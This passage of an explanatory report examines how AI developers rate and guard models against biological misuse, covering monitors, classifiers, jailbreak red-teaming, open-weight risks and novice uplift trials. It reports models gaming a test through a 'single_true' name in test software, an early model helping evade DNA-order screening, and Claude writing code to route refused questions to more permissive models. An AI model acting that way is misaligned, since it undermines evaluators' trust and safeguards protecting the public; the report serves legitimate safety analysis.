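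The rating comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for severe risks. Two levels matter in biology and chemistry:

- **High:** the model could give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training, enabling them to create known threats.
- **Critical:** the model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without human intervention.

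These roughly match Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2, so a request about anthrax falls under High.

According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), the company won't release a High model until it is confident that it has reduced the risks enough. A group of company leaders assesses the remaining risk and a board committee oversees the decision, but no outsider has to agree. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* records that the company gave ChatGPT Agent the High rating in July 2025. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra also have it.

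OpenAI gives the rating as a precaution when a model might be able to help a novice, without waiting for proof. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran four tests of laboratory know-how and compared the scores with thresholds based on how well human experts did.

| Test | Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
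| Correcting errors in published laboratory methods | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished laboratory methods | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer because a model that refuses a question may well be able to answer it, and OpenAI wants an upper limit on the model's knowledge. On the third test, Astra scores below the threshold without this rule and above it when its refusals, equivalent to 16 of the 60 questions, count as correct. As OpenAI gets better at training its models to refuse, this kind of test reveals less about their knowledge.

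Astra passed three of the four thresholds on this basis, but OpenAI thinks two of those three tests may have become too easy to be informative. None of the four tests involves a novice working in a laboratory, and OpenAI accepts that laboratory trials may eventually overturn the rating.

To test for the Critical level, OpenAI mostly asks models to predict the results of unpublished biological experiments. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four current tests. These thresholds are less firm because they are based largely on expert opinion, including a survey of 14 outside specialists.

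In one of the older tests, the model had to pick out working proteins from a group of five. It was not supposed to know that only one of them worked, but some early versions of the model figured this out from a name in the test software that included "single_true". OpenAI has retired the test.

### What OpenAI puts around a High model

The first safeguard is the model's own training, which should make ChatGPT refuse plainly harmful requests. For dual-use requests, OpenAI trains it to give a general explanation that an expert could use but leave out the step-by-step detail that a novice would need. Many of ChatGPT's refusals are therefore partial, and a tester has to judge whether an answer revealed too much.

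A two-stage monitor then checks the conversation. The first stage detects only whether the conversation is about biology, and it is fast enough for OpenAI to run on every conversation. The second stage is a model that reasons about the reply and blocks it if the risk is high. It also blocks some help that the chatbot itself might give, such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus.

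With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers for Sol and Terra, the two larger models in the family. These classifiers monitor the numbers inside the model as it writes. If they suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses its output to the user while a separate check determines whether the answer is harmful. Luna, the smallest of the three, has the same High rating but no activation classifiers.

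OpenAI's slower checks cover the whole account. The company may monitor, restrict or ban a suspicious account. It may also invite the owner to apply for trusted access and, in the worst cases, inform the police.

Trusted access is for legitimate scientists whose work the monitor would otherwise block. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Biology Research, admits organisations after checking who they are and what they plan to do. Members can get some dual-use help that ordinary users can't, but they are still monitored and the most dangerous help stays blocked. Because the programme vets organisations, it may suit a university better than an independent researcher. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) also lists trust-based access among the safeguards for GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI's model for life scientists.

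### One answer or many

OpenAI is less concerned about a single answer getting past one layer of safeguards than about a person who keeps coming back. It expects that an attacker would need repeated help tailored to whatever had just gone wrong in the laboratory, so frequent refusals or a ban would seriously hinder them.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 give this some support. The monitor caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases in a deliberately difficult set of examples. If every dangerous question had an independent 5.2% chance of getting past it, someone who needed one answer would get it at the first attempt about one time in 19, and someone who needed three would get all three at the first attempt about one time in 7,000. A project with dozens of questions would almost certainly set off the monitor many times.

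The London testers wanted one list and one recipe, and this defence handles that kind of request worst. A universal jailbreak would also undermine the calculation, because whatever got the first question past the monitor would probably get the second past it too.

The monitor's two scans seem to miss many of the same cases. It caught 87.7% of cases when it scanned prompts and 89.7% when it scanned answers. If a case counts as caught when either scan flags it, and the scans failed independently, only about 1.3% of cases would get past both. The actual figure is about four times that, perhaps because a well-disguised question tends to get an innocent-looking answer. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate alongside these figures, so they don't show how many harmless conversations the monitor stops.

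### From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra

Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI had expert red teams attack the model's biology safeguards. With sustained effort, they found jailbreaks that got the model itself to give dangerous answers. OpenAI reports that the monitor detected the most important of these jailbreaks, and that the launch version blocked every serious one the testers had verified.

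These attacks are hard to stage because few people can both attack a model skillfully and judge whether a biological answer is dangerous. OpenAI pairs skilled attackers with biologists for its most sophisticated tests. The New York Times didn't mention any such pairing in the London test.

Two outside organisations assessed GPT-5.5. CAISI tested whether the model might help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security, and found no broad increase in help over a version of GPT-5 without refusals. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 consistently recognised high-risk prompts and answered them only in general terms. But SecureBio hadn't systematically tried to jailbreak the model, and remained concerned that it could help experts plan.

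OpenAI also launched a biology bug bounty for GPT-5.5, with rewards of up to $25,000. Researchers join by invitation or application. They must use a single jailbreak strategy to get the model to answer a series of biological questions that it should refuse. The bounty therefore tests for universal jailbreaks, so someone who found a reliable way to get one very dangerous answer might not qualify.

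The bounty began after the model's release, so the researchers attack the safeguards that customers face, and OpenAI can repair a weakness quickly. But any weakness they find has been open to everyone since launch.

GPT-5.6 followed in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's own tests of the models' refusals, without the monitor, show how the behaviour changed:

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
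|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to the most dangerous requests | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Safe responses to dual-use requests | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| Harmless requests not refused | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.6 was a little less safe than its predecessor but much less likely to refuse harmless requests. The earlier GPT-5.4 had wrongly refused about 30% of the harmless requests in this test. With Astra, OpenAI cut unsafe responses to the most dangerous requests from 5.7% to 0.2%, while wrongly refused harmless requests rose only from 1.1% to 2.2%.

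SecureBio also found an improvement between the same two models, but its results are less flattering. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. Astra almost never failed OpenAI's test of the most dangerous requests, and much of the gap between the two organisations' results probably comes from differences in what they think a model should refuse. After testing GPT-5.6, SecureBio also noted that the answers a model does give can vary a lot in how risky they are.

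OpenAI can also switch Astra to a stricter mode, in which it treats a wider set of dual-use biology questions with caution. In OpenAI's testing, Astra gave safe responses to 97.7% of the prompts in this mode. OpenAI describes the mode as being for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. It has confirmed that it applies such a mode to higher-risk accounts for hacking, but for biology it has said only that the mode is available in high-risk scenarios.

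If OpenAI does use the setting in biology, it is a sensible compromise between ignoring suspicious accounts and banning them. A virologist flagged by mistake would still have a working chatbot, though a less useful one. An attacker might waste time on the vaguer answers without noticing the change. But the setting applies only to the flagged account, so it does little against someone who opens a new one.

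### GPT-6.2 and a refusal that went missing

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026. Both have a High rating in biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test that asks an AI agent to get an order past the checks DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous requests. Earlier OpenAI models refused every time in pre-release testing, even with their biology classifiers off. An early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, also with its classifiers off, refused only 2.1% of the requests. In some cases it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then kept helping, but this substitution offers little protection if the same help would work for the dangerous sequence.

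SecureBio received the model on 26 October and reported preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the one without classifiers refused every request in the test. The outside testers could check the repair before launch, unlike with GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards.

No customer would have got this help by simply asking. The versions with full safeguards blocked every request throughout, because the classifiers caught those the model had stopped refusing. This supports having several layers of safeguards, but layers can also hide a failure. A test of the finished product would have shown a perfect score without revealing that one of the two layers, the model's own refusals, had almost vanished. SecureBio points out that a jailbreak might get past the classifiers, and that OpenAI might switch them off for trusted users. In either case, the model's own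 refusals would be the only safeguard left.

The episode also shows that refusals don't automatically carry over from one version of a model to the next. GPT-6 Astra's good score in September did not predict how an early GPT-6.2 Astra would do in October. The perfect score after the repair applies only to this test, so the model may also have lost other refusals that SecureBio didn't test for.

GPT-6.2's biological knowledge had changed less. SecureBio found it slightly better than GPT-6 Astra in virology and worse in molecular biology, with no sudden jump. OpenAI is still adding tests for more advanced abilities. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, using 21 private results from seven academics. Another measures how much of a simulated laboratory project the model can carry out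 alone. These tests are more relevant to the Critical level than to a novice asking about anthrax.

### Gemini

Google's Frontier Safety Framework, its counterpart to the Preparedness Framework, sets "critical capability levels" for severe dangers, including biological weapons. The most useful figures on Gemini's safeguards come from outside tests.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's added filter made it refuse more often in SecureBio's tests, but FAR.AI found that a universal jailbreak for the model was cheap. Both findings can be true because a filter can be good at stopping people who ask directly and still be cheap to defeat with a program that combines known tricks. FAR.AI's price covers several subjects, so it doesn't show what defeating Gemini's biology safeguards alone would cost.

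A proper comparison with ChatGPT would require knowing, for both systems, how many dangerous conversations the monitor misses, how many harmless questions the model refuses, and what happens to an account that keeps trying to get dangerous answers.

### Why open-weight models are different

Safeguards like OpenAI's monitor, activation classifiers and account checks run on the company's computers, so they don't protect a downloaded open-weight model.

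An open-weight model comes with its trained refusals, but anyone who downloads it can change the parameters that produce them. Further training can weaken the refusals, and it takes far less work than building the model did. Users could retrain their own copies to answer questions the original refused, and the developer would not know.

Developers also can't fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. When OpenAI fixes a jailbreak in ChatGPT, it changes the system that everyone uses. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but it can't recall the old one, which an attacker would want to keep. If the London chatbot was an open-weight model, the institute's findings could improve only the developer's next release.

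Open weights let a hospital run a model without sending patients' details to a company, and they let researchers examine the model in ways that a hosted chatbot doesn't allow. But a developer can't withdraw the weights once they've been published, so it has to decide beforehand whether the model is safe enough.

Filtering the training data is more promising for these models than refusals, because users can't simply unlock knowledge that a model never acquired. Developers could also filter the data for protein models, which learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text and help scientists predict how proteins behave or design new ones. For example, they could leave out proteins from the most dangerous viruses.

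Leaving dangerous proteins out of a model's training data has limits too. Dangerous proteins often have harmless relatives, and a model may learn some of the same patterns from them. If the missing sequences are in public databases, a skilled user can add them back with further training. And a vaccine designer may need the proteins that the developer left out.

A developer can instead keep a biological tool private, but this gives little protection if someone else can have an AI agent rebuild the tool from the published paper. On 26 October 2026, the institute published one study on filtering the training data of protein models and another on whether coding agents can rebuild published biological tools.

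SecureBio's own rebuilding test, ReproBAIT, gives an agent scientific papers that describe biological AI models and requires it to reproduce the models independently. A score of 100% means the copy performs as well as the original did in the paper. On the same six tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 69% and a version of GPT-6 Astra without refusals reached 83%. A similar version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, depending on the task, so some of its copies were better than the originals.

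Scores in this range weaken the case for relying on secrecy once the method is public. They don't show that an agent could rebuild any biological tool, since a larger one might need private data or far more computing power. Nor would a copied tool give a novice the skill to use it. But an expert who lacks programming experience could gain a lot. SecureBio reached a similar conclusion about GPT-5.6, which it thought could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with limited computing experience.

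### The adaptation buffer

Even if dangerous abilities eventually reach open-weight models, the institute argues, strong safeguards on leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude are useful because they provide time to prepare. This time is called the adaptation buffer.

The length of the buffer depends partly on how fast costs fall. Suppose that a model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million to build today, and that a careless developer can afford $1 million. If the cost falls to a third each year, the careless developer can build the model after a little over four years. If it falls to a tenth each year, the wait is two years. In general, if the cost falls by a factor of *k* each year, the wait is log(*C*/*B*) / log *k* years, where *C* is today's cost and *B* is the careless developer's budget. (These figures are invented.)

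The calculation is optimistic, because a careless developer might already have the money to build the model. If five companies can build it today and one of them publishes the weights after six months, the buffer lasts six months, even if the other four guard their models well. Theft of the weights would also end the buffer, and a hosted model with very weak safeguards would nearly end it. Better safeguards at OpenAI can therefore keep OpenAI from ending the buffer, but they can't extend it past the point at which a less careful competitor catches up.

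OpenAI similarly warned in June 2025 that other organisations might not take the same precautions, and that the world might soon face widely available AI help in biology alongside easier access to DNA synthesis. It recommended stronger screening of DNA orders, earlier detection of new pathogens and better protection of infrastructure against biological threats. These measures would help whichever model an attacker used, including one with no safeguards.

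Trusted access makes the buffer more useful. If vetted researchers can use the strongest models to develop vaccines and tests while attackers mostly can't, they get a head start. Safeguards that also block these researchers would waste some of that time.

AI may weaken the defences that the buffer is supposed to give people time to build. On SecureBio's test of how well models can get past DNA screening, versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra without refusals scored 72.6%, 72.8% and 69.8%. The scores have levelled off for now, and SecureBio doubted whether GPT-6 Astra's best single answer would be practical. Still, a government that plans to rely on screening would be wise to test it against these models while they remain behind safeguards.

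The buffer also helps only if somebody uses it, and a company that delays an attacker by a year can't make a government fund a disease-detection network in that time.

The table below compares the developers' safeguards. A blank cell doesn't mean that a company lacks the safeguard.

| Developer | Trained refusals | Classifiers | Account checks | Access for vetted researchers | Outside testing | A published result |
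|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, with a stricter setting since GPT-6 Astra | Two-stage monitor, plus activation classifiers on some models | Review, restrictions and bans | Trusted Access for Biology Research | UK institute, CAISI, SecureBio, FAR.AI, private red teams | GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio wanted refused |
| Anthropic | Yes | Fable's classifier sends flagged biology questions to Opus | Keeps traffic for 30 days to detect attacks; can close accounts | Life Sciences Verification Program | UK institute, CAISI, SecureBio, FAR.AI | FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 |
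| Google | Yes | Filter added to Gemini 3.1 Pro | | | UK institute, SecureBio, FAR.AI | FAR.AI put a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro at under $300 |
| xAI | | | | | SecureBio, FAR.AI | FAR.AI put a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $58 |
| Open-weight developers | Users can remove them | None on private copies, unless users add them | None on private copies | | UK institute | About 15 times easier to break than closed models |

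## Tests and trials of how much chatbots help novices in biology

If every safeguard failed and someone with no scientific training got an answer like the one in London, they would have a list of materials and a recipe. That would make them more dangerous only if they could follow the recipe and couldn't have found something as good online.

Researchers have tried to measure how much chatbots help novices in biology with increasingly realistic tests. The easiest is to give a model written questions. Having novices write a laboratory plan with a model's help takes more effort, and having them work in a laboratory takes far more. The results are less dramatic in the more realistic tests. Models comfortably beat biologists on written questions, but the largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit for novices who had access to them. That trial used models from mid-2025, which are now several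 generations old, and nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models.

### Question tests

The AI Security Institute has a private set of more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. It gave them to people with relevant doctorates or similar professional experience, who scored 38%. According to its Trends Report, a model first outscored these experts in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best models scored up to 60% more than they did.

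That gain is relative, so a score 60% higher than 38% is about 61% (38 × 1.6), not 98%. The institute also has troubleshooting questions about common problems in experiments. Experts scored 44% on the biology questions, and the best models scored almost 90% higher, or about 84%. This gain is also relative, since adding the two percentages would give an impossible 134%.

A score of 61% means many answers were still wrong or incomplete, and a novice may not be able to tell which. The troubleshooting result is more worrying, because people working alone in a laboratory often get stuck and have nobody to ask. By late 2025, every leading model the institute tested beat the experts at troubleshooting. Models had also overtaken experts on questions that include a photograph, such as one of a dish that might be contaminated.

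In an essay for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a researcher who helped run the laboratory trial recalls that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions, even though the questions were in the experts' own specialties.

But these tests leave out the user. Experts usually write the questions, in technical language, and include the details that matter. A novice may not know the terms or which details to include. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) make this argument about their own trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind a chatbot.) They suggest that novices may not know what to ask next, or notice when an answer is wrong.

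Newer question tests resemble laboratory work more closely but still don't involve novices. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in which a model must interpret raw data from routine experiments. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) uses a simulator to check models' plans for assembling DNA, and cautions that this doesn't directly measure whether a model improves laboratory results.

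*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices only on computer-based tasks. Ten people from fields like English and philosophy spent two months on written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did coding tasks. Novices with a model were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Nearly 90% reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

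The fourfold gain started from a low score. *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, reports that novices scored 5% without a model and 17% with one, so even with help they got about five in six questions wrong. The questions were evidently very hard, since experts did worse than the assisted novices on most of the sets that experts had also taken. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices missed some of the benefit of the models even before any lab work.

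### Written plans

A protocol is step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and the London recipe was in effect one. The institute asked people without scientific training to write protocols for viral recovery, which means producing a live virus from its genetic material. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading models as for a group who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

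Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported the 4.7-fold increase in odds as "almost five times more likely", which is a natural reading but not quite right, because odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The institute didn't publish the success rates. If, hypothetically, 20% of the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, their odds would be 20/80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175 for the group with a model, which is a success rate of 1.175/2.175, or about 54%. The group with a model would then be 2.7 times as likely to succeed as the internet group.

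In general, if a proportion *p* of the internet group succeeds and the odds ratio is *R*, the proportion in the other group is *Rp*/(1 − *p* + *Rp*). The result depends heavily on the starting point:

| Internet group (invented) | With a model, at 4.7 times the odds | Across the interval, 2.8 to 7.9 | How many times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 9% | 5% to 14% | 4.4 |
| 20% | about 54% | 41% to 66% | 2.7 |
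| 50% | about 82% | 74% to 89% | 1.6 |

The model helped a good deal in every row, but in the first row most people with a model still failed, while in the last row half of them would have succeeded without it. The published figure is consistent with both situations, even though they are very different for someone trying to judge the danger.

The word "feasible" also needs careful interpretation. The institute scores AI-written protocols out of ten, and any protocol scoring under five lacks at least one essential component. It tested some of these protocols in a laboratory to check the scores, which is better than relying on opinion. But it does not report that it tested the novices' own protocols, or that any novice could have followed one.

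Models started producing feasible protocols without a novice's help in late 2024, so a leading model in May 2026 could plausibly write a sound recipe once its safeguards had failed. But the institute's tests covered different procedures, so they can't show whether the London recipe was sound.

At least one planning trial has used models from 2026, but it was very small. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by the AI company Reflection in November 2026, describes an exercise in which 20 people with no scientific background and at most an undergraduate education planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. They used either an early version of Reflection's model Beam or the Chinese model Kimi K3, and specialists scored their plans. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and one participant's result was far from the rest.

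The comparison can't establish Reflection's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. It compared the models only with each other, so two models that both helped enormously would also have produced similar scores. And with about ten people per model, it could have detected only a huge difference between them.

Exercises on paper can be much larger than this. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study that compared an unreleased model with internet access on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable teams of non-experts. The largest laboratory trial, by Hong and colleagues, had 153 participants.

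### The trial with 153 novices

The research group Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The participants were mostly undergraduates, about half of them from biological subjects, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups first had four hours of training in how to use a model, so that the trial would not simply compare people who knew how to use one with people who didn't.

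Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The five tasks all used harmless materials: measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an RNA sample. The middle three formed the core sequence, which stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

Participants knew the goal of each task but had to find a method themselves and choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked, but nobody would help them. The internet group could read discussion forums but not post questions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

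The group with AI could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with the safety classifiers turned off. The trial is especially relevant to the UK AI Security Institute's anthrax test because it measures roughly what a novice could do without those filters, and with eight weeks of follow-up questions instead of a single answer.

The main result was that few people in either group completed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. On the fifth task, assembling DNA, slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it.

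The strongest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. If the models made no difference, a gap that large in the AI group's favour would arise by luck about 6% of the time, just above the usual cut-off of 5%. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and the probability fell below the cut-off. These results suggest a benefit, but the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks. With four independent tests, the chance that at least one meets the cut-off by luck is about 19%.

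The researchers also looked at how far people got before they stopped. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. These steps aren't independent, since someone who never starts a task also misses all its later steps, but the pattern suggests that the models helped people get started. An attacker isn't limited to the trial's 156 hours, so a head start could matter more outside the trial.

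Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, a modest benefit. The range around that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, also allows for slight harm or for more than doubling the success rate.

Over the eight weeks, participants in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while those who had AI became less convinced that it was helping. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

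### Why the results look so different

In the institute's internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. But the institute has published no success rates for these, and no comparison with people who lacked a model. Its results are therefore compatible with the trial, where the model made no measurable difference even though some novices succeeded, four with a model and five without one.

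The institute also found that novices who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for this link in the cell-growing task and didn't find it, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fairly strong one. A link would be hard to interpret anyway, because the people who ask a model the most questions may also be the most determined, and might have done better than the others without it.

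Sample size explains part of the disagreement. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and 150 people would have been enough to detect that gap. The real rates were so low that two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like this would have missed the effect about 64% of the time, so the trial isn't proof that chatbots don't help.

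Even so, the sample was large enough for one informative comparison. If AI had raised the odds of finishing the core sequence by a factor of 4.7, as it did for writing protocols, the 6.6% in the internet group would have become about 25% in the AI group, or 19 people. Only four finished. The trial's margin of error allows for a true rate of up to about 17%, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall. AI seems to have helped less with lab work than with writing protocols, at least for models of that period. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different people and tasks.

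The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. A protocol may tell a novice to keep a sample clean, but it takes practice to do that without thinking and to see at a glance that something has gone wrong. This would also explain the popularity of YouTube, where novices can watch how someone else does the work with their hands.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), by Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio, argues that this explanation lumps together very different skills. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, that learning to follow a long procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose a failure no manual covers takes years. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only the foundational skills, so inexperience is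 a poor safeguard.

The trial partly supports both sides. In favour of Jia and colleagues, more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. But almost nobody completed the whole sequence, even in a well-stocked laboratory. Much of Jia and colleagues' evidence that the skills are common also comes from people who have teachers and teammates, such as the 7,500 students who enter a yearly engineering-biology competition. A lone attacker would be more like the trial's participants.

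### How much of it was bad advice?

Some of the novices failed because the models had given them wrong information, not because they lacked manual skill, so better models might make a difference. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on the DNA task. Before starting the practical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list and the right way of joining them, which can be done entirely at a computer.

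Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got as far as requesting materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having made the right choice, and 12 of those 56 (21%) went on to succeed. Poor practical skill doesn't explain all the failures, because many people had requested several pieces, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 were using an approach that could have worked, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was 12 in 29 (41%).

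Newer models could produce different results because, according to Rodriguez and colleagues, the models of 2026 no longer make these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. If all 60 people had started with a workable approach and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the DNA task instead of 12.

That figure is probably too high. The 29 who got the choice right may have been more careful participants, and so better at the practical work. The figure also covers only one of the three tasks in the core sequence, and a successful attacker needs to complete all of them. But the direction is hard to dispute, and it makes the trial's main result a poor guide to a chatbot released in 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against treating that result as a worst case.

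Automated laboratories, as well as better advice, could change the result. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and coordinate the machines that carry it out. The person asking needs much less practical skill, but people still built the laboratory, prepared the materials and fixed some of the breakdowns. The published demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. Turner notes that the study describing AutoDNA doesn't measure how much the laboratory might help a novice.

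The obvious next step is to repeat the trial with current models. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for its more capable models. Until somebody publishes results, OpenAI and Anthropic are basing their precautionary ratings of how much their models help novices on question tests and exercises on paper. These kinds of evidence looked most alarming in 2025 and turned out to overstate what people could do.

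### What this means for an answer like London's

The London answer was a written plan, so the institute's protocol study is the closest match. On that evidence, a novice with a leading model is considerably more likely to get a workable plan than one with a search engine. This doesn't mean the novice could then carry it out. People who used AI in the trial had far more help than one answer, sending an average of 23 messages a day, but they finished the core sequence no more often than people without AI.

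The trial also gave participants equipment and materials that an attacker would have to find, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. But participants had only eight weeks and older models. None of the tasks involved anthrax, so the trial's percentages can't simply be applied to the recipe in London.

The trial also doesn't show how much chatbots help people who already have some training, because it excluded them. The experts who read the April transcripts for The New York Times worried more about such people than about beginners, and a trial of novices could find no benefit from chatbots without making that worry less reasonable.

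Even a large effect in the laboratory would not translate directly into attacks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked subject experts and people with strong forecasting records about a much worse result. They predicted that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Doubling that risk would be very serious. The forecasters may have expected the risk to rise less than the uplift because an attacker also has to get the materials, avoid being caught and want to attack in the first place.

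## Evidence from real use and from the security services

Evidence of whether anyone dangerous is asking chatbots for help has to come from the companies that run the chatbots and from the security services, because laboratory trials can't show this. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knows, no company had published such evidence about its own users before.

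Anthropic identified the activity between December 2025 and August 2026. The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm." It withheld their names, institutions and countries. Volz reported that it did so partly because it was uncertain about their aims.

| Subject of the research | What Claude helped with | What Anthropic's biology classifier did |
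|---|---|---|
| Changes that could help the chikungunya virus spread and evade immunity | Nothing at first, later editing | Blocked every request about the original grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Planning, data analysis and editing | Kept the work to two weaker models |
| How the virus family that includes smallpox evades immunity | Drafting a whole grant application in about an hour | Let it through |
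| Venoms, as a source of painkillers and other drugs | Building a collection of toxins and software to design new ones | Mostly let it through |
| Redesigned toxins, described mostly as medical research | Design work and quarterly progress reports | Mostly let it through |

### How Anthropic found them

The chikungunya case involved a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. In May, the classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application suggested that civilians were running the project, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic found this worrying enough to investigate further, even though Claude had given no help.

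Anthropic discovered a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. It banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that had hidden the users' locations, and told other AI companies and government authorities. The operator was back within days. The platform's developer then improved a system that sent questions to more permissive models if Claude would refuse them. The developer had described the code as a remedy for excessive refusals, and Claude wrote much of it.

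Anthropic doesn't say that any of the other four cases began with a blocked request. It banned the accounts in both toxin cases for breaking its rules about location. A scientist doing the same research in a country that Anthropic serves wouldn't have broken those rules, and Anthropic might never have looked at the account. The five cases may therefore reflect where Anthropic looks more than where the risk is greatest.

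The classifier let the toxin work through by design, because it is meant to stop novices from getting help with known weapons of catastrophic power. The researchers were studying new compounds, which could become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes that a filter can't reliably tell research on medicines from research on poisons by the text of a question, and that the company also needs to know who is asking. It therefore wants to offer its models' strongest biological abilities only to vetted users and to keep some records of what customers do. Anthropic benefits commercially if people accept this argument, but the toxin cases support it. In one of them, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague in reports to the programme's funders.

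Anthropic also reports that none of the five cases involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because four of the cases came to light in May, before Fable 5 was on sale. The bird flu case is better evidence that safeguards limit the help people get. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which had looser safeguards and could offer little beyond clerical help and basic planning. The safeguards on the stronger models didn't stop the project, but they probably made Claude much less useful to it.

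None of these cases resembles the London test, in which testers sought a recipe for a known weapon. The scientists in Anthropic's cases were already trained, most had institutional backing, and they wanted help with applications, data and design. They are much closer to the skilled users who worried the experts in April than to the novices in the laboratory trial. The hundreds of people The Wall Street Journal found asking ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons may include more novices, but asking a question is very different from attempting an attack.

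### MI5's assessment

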